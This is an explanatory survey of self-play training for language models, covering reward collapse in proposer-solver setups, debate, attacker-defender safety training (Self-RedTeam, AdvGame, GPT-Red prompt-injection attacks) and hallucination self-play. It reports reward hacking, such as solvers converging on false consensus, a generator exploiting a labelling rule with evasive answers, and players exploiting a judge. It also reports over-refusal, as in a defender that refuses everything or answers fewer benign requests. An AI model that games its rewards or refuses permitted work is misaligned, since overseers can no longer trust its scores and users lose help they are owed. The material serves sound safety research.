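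The solver earns a reward either for matching the real output or for giving answers that match each other. Under the agreement reward, the solver answers 16 times, and each answer earns the share of the 16 that match it. If ten answers are 7, four are 8 and two are 9, each 7 earns 0.625, each 8 earns 0.25 and each 9 earns 0.125, regardless of which is correct. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the real output or the output that the proposer claimed.

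They also built a twin task in a small invented language with 15 operators, in which every accepted program returns exactly one whole number. The table gives accuracy on test questions.

| Solver's reward | Proposer's answer key | Filter | Python task | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | Real output | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
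| Agreement | Proposer's claim | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Real output | Proposer's claim | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Agreement | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Agreement | Proposer's claim | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, accuracy rose under all three reward combinations tested with the filter and collapsed under all four without it.

Agreement normally goes with correctness because both depend on the solver's skill. A solver that can work out the answer will reach it repeatedly. But the agreement reward increases agreement directly, and a solver can earn it by giving the same wrong answer every time. Without the filter, agreement became almost perfect within about 200 training steps while accuracy fell to almost zero. Every answer then earned the full reward, so the training signal did not favour better ones.

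Ambiguous programs make it easier for the solver to settle on a false consensus. If a program prints the members of a set in an order that changes from run to run, the solver can't work out the output by reasoning, so it loses nothing by always giving the same guess. On a clear task, some attempts may find the true output and break the agreement. Pu and colleagues found that once the solver had settled on a false consensus, faulty tasks earned higher rewards than clean ones, so the reward didn't screen out bad data.

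Solvers rewarded for matching the real output failed on the Python task for another reason. The unfiltered proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random hashing, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. The recorded output was only one of several possible ones, so even a correct analysis of the program could receive no reward.

The twin language rules out such ambiguity, so solvers rewarded for the real output stayed near their starting accuracy without the filter, while those rewarded for agreement still declined. This is good evidence that collapse onto self-agreement doesn't depend on the quirks of Python. The evidence that the filter helps when every label is already correct is weaker, because the twin test has only 150 questions. The standard error is about 0.04, too large to distinguish an accuracy of 0.58 without the filter from 0.60 with it.

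Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". On the unfiltered Python task, the agreement solver collapsed sooner when the proposer used real outputs as its answer key. They suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner tasks, on which a false consensus forms more easily. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. On the twin task, the agreement solver also ended with higher accuracy when the answer key came from real outputs (0.38) than when it came from the proposer's claims (0.18).

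In another experiment, the filter let through a chosen share of the faulty programs. Neither role's reward used real outputs.

| Faulty programs admitted | Accuracy on the Python task |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

Admitting 5 percent hardly affected test accuracy, but the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. The gap can therefore reveal a problem before the test score does. Scores on a broader set of tests were even slower to show the damage, and at 40 percent their average was slightly above the starting level.

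In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5 percent of faulty programs. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict filter. Admitting these programs late did far more harm than admitting the same share from the start, which may mean that results vary considerably between runs.

Stability also doesn't guarantee that the solver learns well, which can depend heavily on the reward. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a proposer and solver that learn with feedback from mathematical optimisation software. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 81.6 percent, but only 68.0 percent when the solver had a simple right-or-wrong reward, slightly below the 69.1 percent achieved with the solver left untrained.

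### Falling entropy and repeated tasks

A filter that rejects faulty tasks can still accept the same good task many times. One warning sign is a fall in entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tracked entropy while training two Qwen models with Absolute Zero. Entropy fell in both, though more slowly in a version of the smaller model whose proposer they didn't train.

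They also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better when k was small. The original models did slightly better when k was large, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. A model that solves a problem in 10 percent of attempts has a 99.5 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Training that raises the rate to 60 percent makes the first attempt much more likely to succeed, but barely changes the chance of at least one success in 50.

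This pattern suggests that self-play mainly raises the probability of solutions the model could already find. Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play can't find a solution that had zero probability under the original model. Retraining on won games has the same limit.

Li and colleagues examined how tasks repeat. R-Zero penalises questions in the same batch that share wording, but the question-writer can still return to questions from earlier rounds, or change the story while keeping the calculation. For instance, it can turn a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits into one about the wheels of different vehicles.

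GPT-4o compared R-Zero's new questions with the most similar earlier ones, and the share it classified as equivalent rose from 71 to 84 percent during training. The 4B model's average mathematics score under R-Zero peaked at 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 after five, close to its starting score.

R-Diverse has another model translate each question into a Python program that would solve it, then compares the programs. It penalises questions whose programs resemble those from the current batch or earlier rounds, and mixes some old questions into the solver's training. The share of repeated questions fell from 59 to 53 percent, and the average mathematics score reached 52.6 after five rounds. Without the penalty for resembling earlier questions, the average was 49.9.

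R-Diverse still uses majority answers as labels, so wrong labels alone don't explain R-Zero's decline. Wrong labels may still limit how long the improvement lasts. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report that a related method, which retrains a model on its own labels, improved two models for three rounds, one from 37.1 to 40.3 and the other from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought little gain or a loss, which they attribute to errors accumulating in the labels.

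### Tasks drawn from outside material

Wei and colleagues argue that self-play needs outside material. They give the example of someone who could only interact with a Python interpreter, who might learn everything about Python but would not learn what real software projects contain. Their bug-setter did best when it could also undo real changes from a project's history. They also cite SPICE, a 2025 method that draws its tasks from a collection of documents, and say it improves general reasoning more than methods without such a collection.

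Yu and colleagues tested how examples affect the variety of tasks that models write. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. Without examples, the most varied set of 1,000 tasks scored 12.0. Tasks written using a whole dataset of 175 instructions as a guide scored 29.1, while the dataset itself scored 20.0. Expanding on only a few examples kept the tasks closer to the originals. The experiment measured only variety, not whether training on these tasks produces a better model.

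A task drawn from an outside document may not come with a way to mark the answer. For writing and other open-ended work, developers usually need a learned judge. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on 150 comparisons involving misleading length, formatting or tone. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 36 to 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A written scoring guide raised the range to between 64 and 84 percent.

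### Whether the gains are themselves confounded

A higher score after self-play doesn't prove that the self-set tasks taught the model anything. In 2025 researchers found that random rewards improved some models, and that test questions had leaked into pretraining data. Pretraining may therefore influence both how a model responds to training and how it scores. Except for Wei and colleagues' model and one Llama model, all the models trained by self-play here come from the Qwen family, so a peculiarity of Qwen's pretraining could affect most of the evidence.

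*Survive or Collapse* reports that, with the filter on, accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.67 even when neither the solver's reward nor the proposer's used the programs' real output. The filter used an interpreter to reject faulty programs but did not give the model the output of the others. The model must therefore have been able to work out many of the answers already, and training made it do so more reliably. With real outputs, accuracy was only slightly higher, at 0.71.

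Other results also suggest that training brings out abilities the model already has. Absolute Zero, SPIRAL and R-Zero trained on code, games and mathematics respectively, yet all three raised Qwen3-4B-Base's MMLU-Pro score by between 14 and 16 points. These similar gains may partly reflect something simple, like learning to finish an answer in the expected format. The base Qwen2.5-7B model reached 46.8 after Absolute Zero training, while the assistant version made by Qwen's developers scored 46.7. Self-play's 7-point gain looks less remarkable because conventional training produced about the same result.

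Newer test questions help to rule out leakage. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so its pretraining should not include the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Absolute Zero raised the coder model's score on that exam from 3.3 to 10.0 percent. This is evidence of some real improvement, but the gain is only two more correct answers out of 30. R-Diverse raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on the 2024 AIME from 13.9 to 24.5 percent, while its score on the 2025 exam fell from 16.7 to 12.2 percent. Leaked older questions could explain the difference, but so could chance on such short exams, and the 4B model improved on both exams.

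Self-play raised Llama's average by only 3.2 points, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a weaker starting model. Training on human-selected problems raised it by only 4.5 points, so the difference between Llama and Qwen isn't specific to self-play. It could reflect differences in skill, leaked questions or both.

Several papers control for parts of this problem. Wei and colleagues gave their human-data model the same starting point, so leaked questions could have helped both models. Pu and colleagues used an invented language that the model could not have memorised, though their clearest gains came from Python. Chae and colleagues compared many attempts per question to see whether training had added new solutions. Wei and colleagues mention SWE-rebench, which keeps collecting fresh software problems to avoid leakage, but they tested their model on fixed sets. None of these papers' main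 comparisons includes a run with random rewards, which would show how much a model improves without useful feedback.

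## Attackers, defenders and debaters trained from one model, 2018 to 2026

No program can check most arguments or advice the way a Python interpreter can check what code prints. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using a second copy of the model as a critic. The two copies take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so developers can train both copies by self-play.

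### Debate

The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one debater states a false total for 1,024 invoices, far too many for the judge to add up. The opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. If these add up to the false total, at least one must be false, and the opponent asks for that half to be split again. After ten splits only one invoice is left, and the judge can read it to check the claimed amount.

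Irving and colleagues tested the debate game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole digit competed over which pixels to reveal. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The debaters chose their pixels by tree search, so the experiment did not test self-play training.

A judge's random mistakes tend to average out over many debates, but systematic ones don't. If the judge reads every handwritten 1 on an invoice as a 7, a debater can win by defending the resulting wrong total. Both copies of the model then learn to defend such totals, much as models learn to write long answers for judges that prefer them. More training makes the copies better at finding invoices that the judge misreads. An honest debater may also be unable to find the flaw in an opponent's argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul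 Christiano described long arguments with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained language models to debate reading-comprehension questions about stories that the judge, another language model, couldn't read in full. After self-play training, the judge's accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points. It did not rise when they trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent. This is encouraging, because each debater had to defend the wrong answer as often as the right one. But the judge could rely on the debaters' quotations from the story, and many real disputes have no such text to quote.

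### One model as attacker and defender

Safety training can use a similar contest. An attacker writes prompts meant to draw a harmful answer from a language model, and a defender tries to respond safely. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model in both roles. They call the method Self-RedTeam and first released it in 2025. Each round has five steps:

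1. The model, instructed to attack, receives a request that is either harmful or only looks harmful. It rewrites the request without changing the intent.
2. The same model, instructed to defend, answers the rewritten request. Neither role sees the other's reasoning.
3. A classifier called WildGuard decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.
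4. The defender gains reward for a harmless answer, for refusing a harmful request and for answering a benign one, and loses reward for the opposites. The attacker's reward is the reverse.
5. Both rewards update the same network.

Smaller rewards keep the output in the right format and discourage the attacker from changing the intent of the request.

Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of this game, the defender responds safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium. They assume that the defender's payoff is −1 for an unsafe response, at least 0 for a safe one, and exactly 0 for a refusal. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt. An attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium payoff could be no higher than −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing every prompt, so it would gain by switching, which is impossible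 at an equilibrium.

"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, so the guarantee does not cover unsafe responses that the reward model scores as safe. The theorem also does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The proof treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually pick their words partly at random. With random responses, the argument guarantees only an average reward of at least 0 for each prompt. If a safe and helpful response earns 1 and an unsafe one earns −1, a defender that responded unsafely to some prompt 40 percent of the time would still average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An attacker that could hold the defender to 0 with other prompts would never send this one, so the fault could persist at an equilibrium.

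The measured gains don't depend on the theorem. In four models that had already had standard safety training, Self-RedTeam improved measures of harmful-request handling by an average of 33 to 45 percent relative to their starting values. The table compares Self-RedTeam with training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks, with both methods applied to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Both also included ordinary fine-tuning to preserve the model's conversational ability.

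| Training | Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Disguised benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.9% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| Defender only | 12.2% | 50.5% | 98.8% |
| Self-play | 8.0% | 37.2% | 96.9% |

Self-play gave better protection but slightly more unnecessary refusals. The attack success rate of PAIR, an outside program that keeps refining a single prompt, fell from 21.8 to 10.8 percent. The rate for X-Teaming fell only from 76 to 66 percent. X-Teaming spreads an attack over several turns, whereas the training game had just one.

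Training both roles also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30 percent. To check whether the model had overfit to WildGuard, Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a different classifier as judge. This version did better than the WildGuard-trained one on 8 of 11 safety measures, which makes overfitting to one classifier less likely but doesn't rule out errors that both classifiers share.

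### A defender that always refuses

In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out that a defender can satisfy the theorem by refusing every request. If the attacker sends only prompts for which no reply can earn more than 0, refusing everything is a best response. An ideal defender, which refuses only when it should, also earns 0 against this attacker, so the payoff does not distinguish it from a useless one that always refuses.

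This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a guarantee of a useful model, but it is weaker against the game that Liu and colleagues trained, where half the original requests are benign. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmless response earns 1 point, and that deciding correctly whether to refuse earns another point while deciding wrongly loses one. A defender that always refuses earns 2 points on a harmful request and 1 − 1 = 0 on a benign one, for an average of 1. The ideal defender averages 2.

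Penalising unnecessary refusals creates a difficulty for the proof, however. Liu and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies if the additional requirements are treated as limits on the allowed policies. One such limit, that the defender must not refuse benign requests, excludes the always-refusing defender that the proof relies on. The proof would need another permitted defender that is safe on every prompt, and it is much less obvious that one exists.

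### How shared weights couple the two roles

The other objection that La Malfa and colleagues raise concerns training itself. Write x for the attacker's prompt, y for the defender's response, r for the defender's reward and π for the probability that the network assigns to an output. The training method makes each output more or less probable in proportion to the reward it earned, so the two roles push the weights in these directions:

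defender: g_D = E[ r × ∇log π(y|x) ]

attacker: g_A = E[ −r × ∇log π(x) ]

E is the average over games, and ∇ is the gradient, as in TD-Gammon's learning rule. When one network plays both roles, its update is the sum:

g_D + g_A = E[ r × (∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(x)) ]

Each role's gradient here is computed only through its own output. If each gradient also included the effect on the other role's output, the two gradients would sum to exactly zero, because the attacker's expected reward is the negative of the defender's.

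When an attack fails, r is positive, so the update makes the safe response more probable and the failed prompt less probable. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns to avoid prompts it can already handle and becomes self-consistent instead of robust. But an attacker with its own weights would also abandon prompts that fail. The difference with shared weights is that every update to the defender also changes the attacker.

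Suppose a network has only two weights, the defender's gradient g_D is (2, 1), and the attacker's gradient g_A is (−1, 1). The combined update is their sum, (1, 2). To first order, an update improves a role at a rate equal to the dot product of the update and that role's gradient. The attacker's own update would improve it at a rate of (−1)² + 1² = 2, but the combined update improves it at a rate of −1 + 2 = 1, half as fast. The defender improves at a rate of 4 instead of 5.

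With other gradients, training on each role could help the other or barely affect it, since the network receives different instructions for each. The algebra explains how interference can happen, but measuring how much it matters requires an experiment.

### Separate adapters on a frozen base

La Malfa and colleagues propose freezing the original network and training two adapters, one for the attacker and one for the defender, so that updates to either role leave the other's adapter unchanged. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to the frozen ones. It stores the change to each large table of weights as the product of two narrow tables, which keeps it small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, which has about 16.8 million weights, an adapter of width 16 needs only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072.

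The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in their tests. Those tests were set up differently from Liu and colleagues' tests, so the figures are comparable only with one another.

| Test | Model size | Before training | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 3B | 28.2% | 23.4% | 12.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 7B | 27.9% | 17.8% | 16.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 14B | 14.6% | 11.6% | 13.1% |
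| WildJailbreak | 3B | 94.9% | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 7B | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| WildJailbreak | 14B | 84.5% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The adapters did much better than Self-RedTeam in the smallest model, about equally well in the middle one and slightly worse in the largest. If shared weights were a severe handicap, Self-RedTeam should have done worse at every size. Self-RedTeam also changes every weight in the network, while the adapters leave the original weights unchanged. That could explain the 3B result, since Self-RedTeam lowered that model's average score on reasoning tests from 74.5 to 67.1 percent, while the adapters kept it at 73.8.

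Separate adapters seem to produce stronger attackers, although they didn't reliably produce stronger defenders. Against the original 3B and 7B models, Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded in 18 and 9 percent of 100 attempts, and adapter attackers in 35 and 24 percent. Adapter attackers beat Self-RedTeam defenders 17 and 18 percent of the time, while Self-RedTeam attackers beat adapter defenders 6 percent of the time at both sizes. Training with separate adapters was less stable, and some runs collapsed into nonsense.

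### Separately trained players

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker and defender separate networks. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, also drops the zero-sum reward, under which the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither helps the user nor properly refuses a harmful request. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one.

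AdvGame also changes how the players learn. Its judge compares two responses and picks the better one, because language models score single responses inconsistently. It generates training games with a moving average of each network's recent weights, much like the averaged network that the Generals.io agent used against people. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B. Each of the last three rows changes one part of AdvGame.

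| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| AdvGame with a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| AdvGame with single-response scores | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| AdvGame without the moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam, but separate networks can't explain the whole difference. Without the moving average, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on both tests, even though its players shared no weights. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of sharing weights. Training the attacker also mattered, though less than the judge or the moving average.

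The version with single-response scores appeared to earn higher rewards during training than standard AdvGame, but it was less safe in the outside tests. Paulus and colleagues interpret this as the players exploiting the judge, though they note that the two training curves came from different judges and so aren't directly comparable.

In one of the two models trained with AdvGame, greater safety also came with fewer answers to harmless requests. Llama 3.1 answered only 69.9 percent of benign requests that were disguised as harmful, down from 98.8 percent, while Qwen answered 94.4 percent.

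### GPT-Red and its several defenders

OpenAI applied these ideas on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. The attacker specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email.

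In each game, the program picks a task, a defender, and one place where the attacker may insert text. The attacker can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender then carries on with its task. The attacker earns reward if the defender does what the inserted text was designed to make it do. The defender earns reward for resisting and finishing its task, so it can't do well by refusing to work.

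In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that including many defenders, each robust to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to search for the particular weaknesses of the defender it faced. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. Training against varied opponents has the same benefit in games with cyclic strategies.

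They also compared self-play with two kinds of frozen attacker, one that wrote attacks directly and one that could refine them by querying the defender. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to direct prompt injections. When only the attacker was trained, it became good at beating its training partner but worse against unfamiliar defenders.

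During self-play, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every saved version of the defender. If the two sides had only been cycling through the same strategies, the newest attacker should have lost its ability to beat some of the old defenders.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked the model in scenarios kept out of training, fewer than 4 percent of its attempts succeeded. The company trained on the weaker half of one collection of attacks and tested on the stronger half, which is harder than testing on a random sample. But most of these attacks came from GPT-Red, and KataGo's defences also looked strong until researchers trained a new adversary against them. Wallace and colleagues also tested attacks written by people, and caution that human attackers may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never generates.

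### Opposing roles without a ready-made verifier

*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, July 2026) applies opposing roles to hallucination, which it defines as a language model making claims that the document it is working from contradicts or doesn't support. A generator and a detector start from the same base model. The generator answers questions with plausible claims that the document doesn't support, and the detector learns to spot them.

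Like the proposer in Absolute Zero, the generator gets the highest reward for hallucinations that the detector recognises only rarely, in this case over ten attempts. But no code interpreter can check for certain whether a claim is a hallucination, so the generator can also get a high reward by writing a true answer. The detector correctly finds nothing wrong in most attempts, and the program counts these as missed hallucinations. The true answer then enters the detector's training data labelled "hallucinated".

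Yang and colleagues therefore rely on two human sources for the labels. The detector first trains on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the hallucinated passages in model-written text. The later questions come from HotpotQA, which includes the correct answers. A generated claim counts as a hallucination only if it omits the correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the document. The generator learned to exploit this rule too, by giving evasive answers that omitted the correct one without asserting anything false, so the researchers added a penalty for those.

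They tested these checks on 500 samples. Without the checks or the penalty, every sample earned the generator a positive reward, but none of the ten they inspected was an actual hallucination. With both, only 91 samples earned a positive reward, and nine of the ten they inspected were actual hallucinations. Ten is a small sample, but a difference of nine to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

On RAGTruth, three rounds of self-play raised a 7-billion-parameter detector's score from 67.4 to 74.3, close to the 74.5 of the much larger GPT-4o. The score combines how many hallucinations a detector finds with how often its warnings are right. Further training on RAGTruth's human labels without self-play reached only 70.1. The detector learned to write out its reasoning without examples from people or stronger models, but it still relied on external labels, so Yang and colleagues' description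 of the method as working without external supervision is only partly true.

A separate experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model tested whether the generator needed to improve. On 11 detection tasks, the detector's average rose from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round of self-play and 84.4 after two. With a frozen generator and the same amount of training, it rose to 83.3 and then fell to 73.6.
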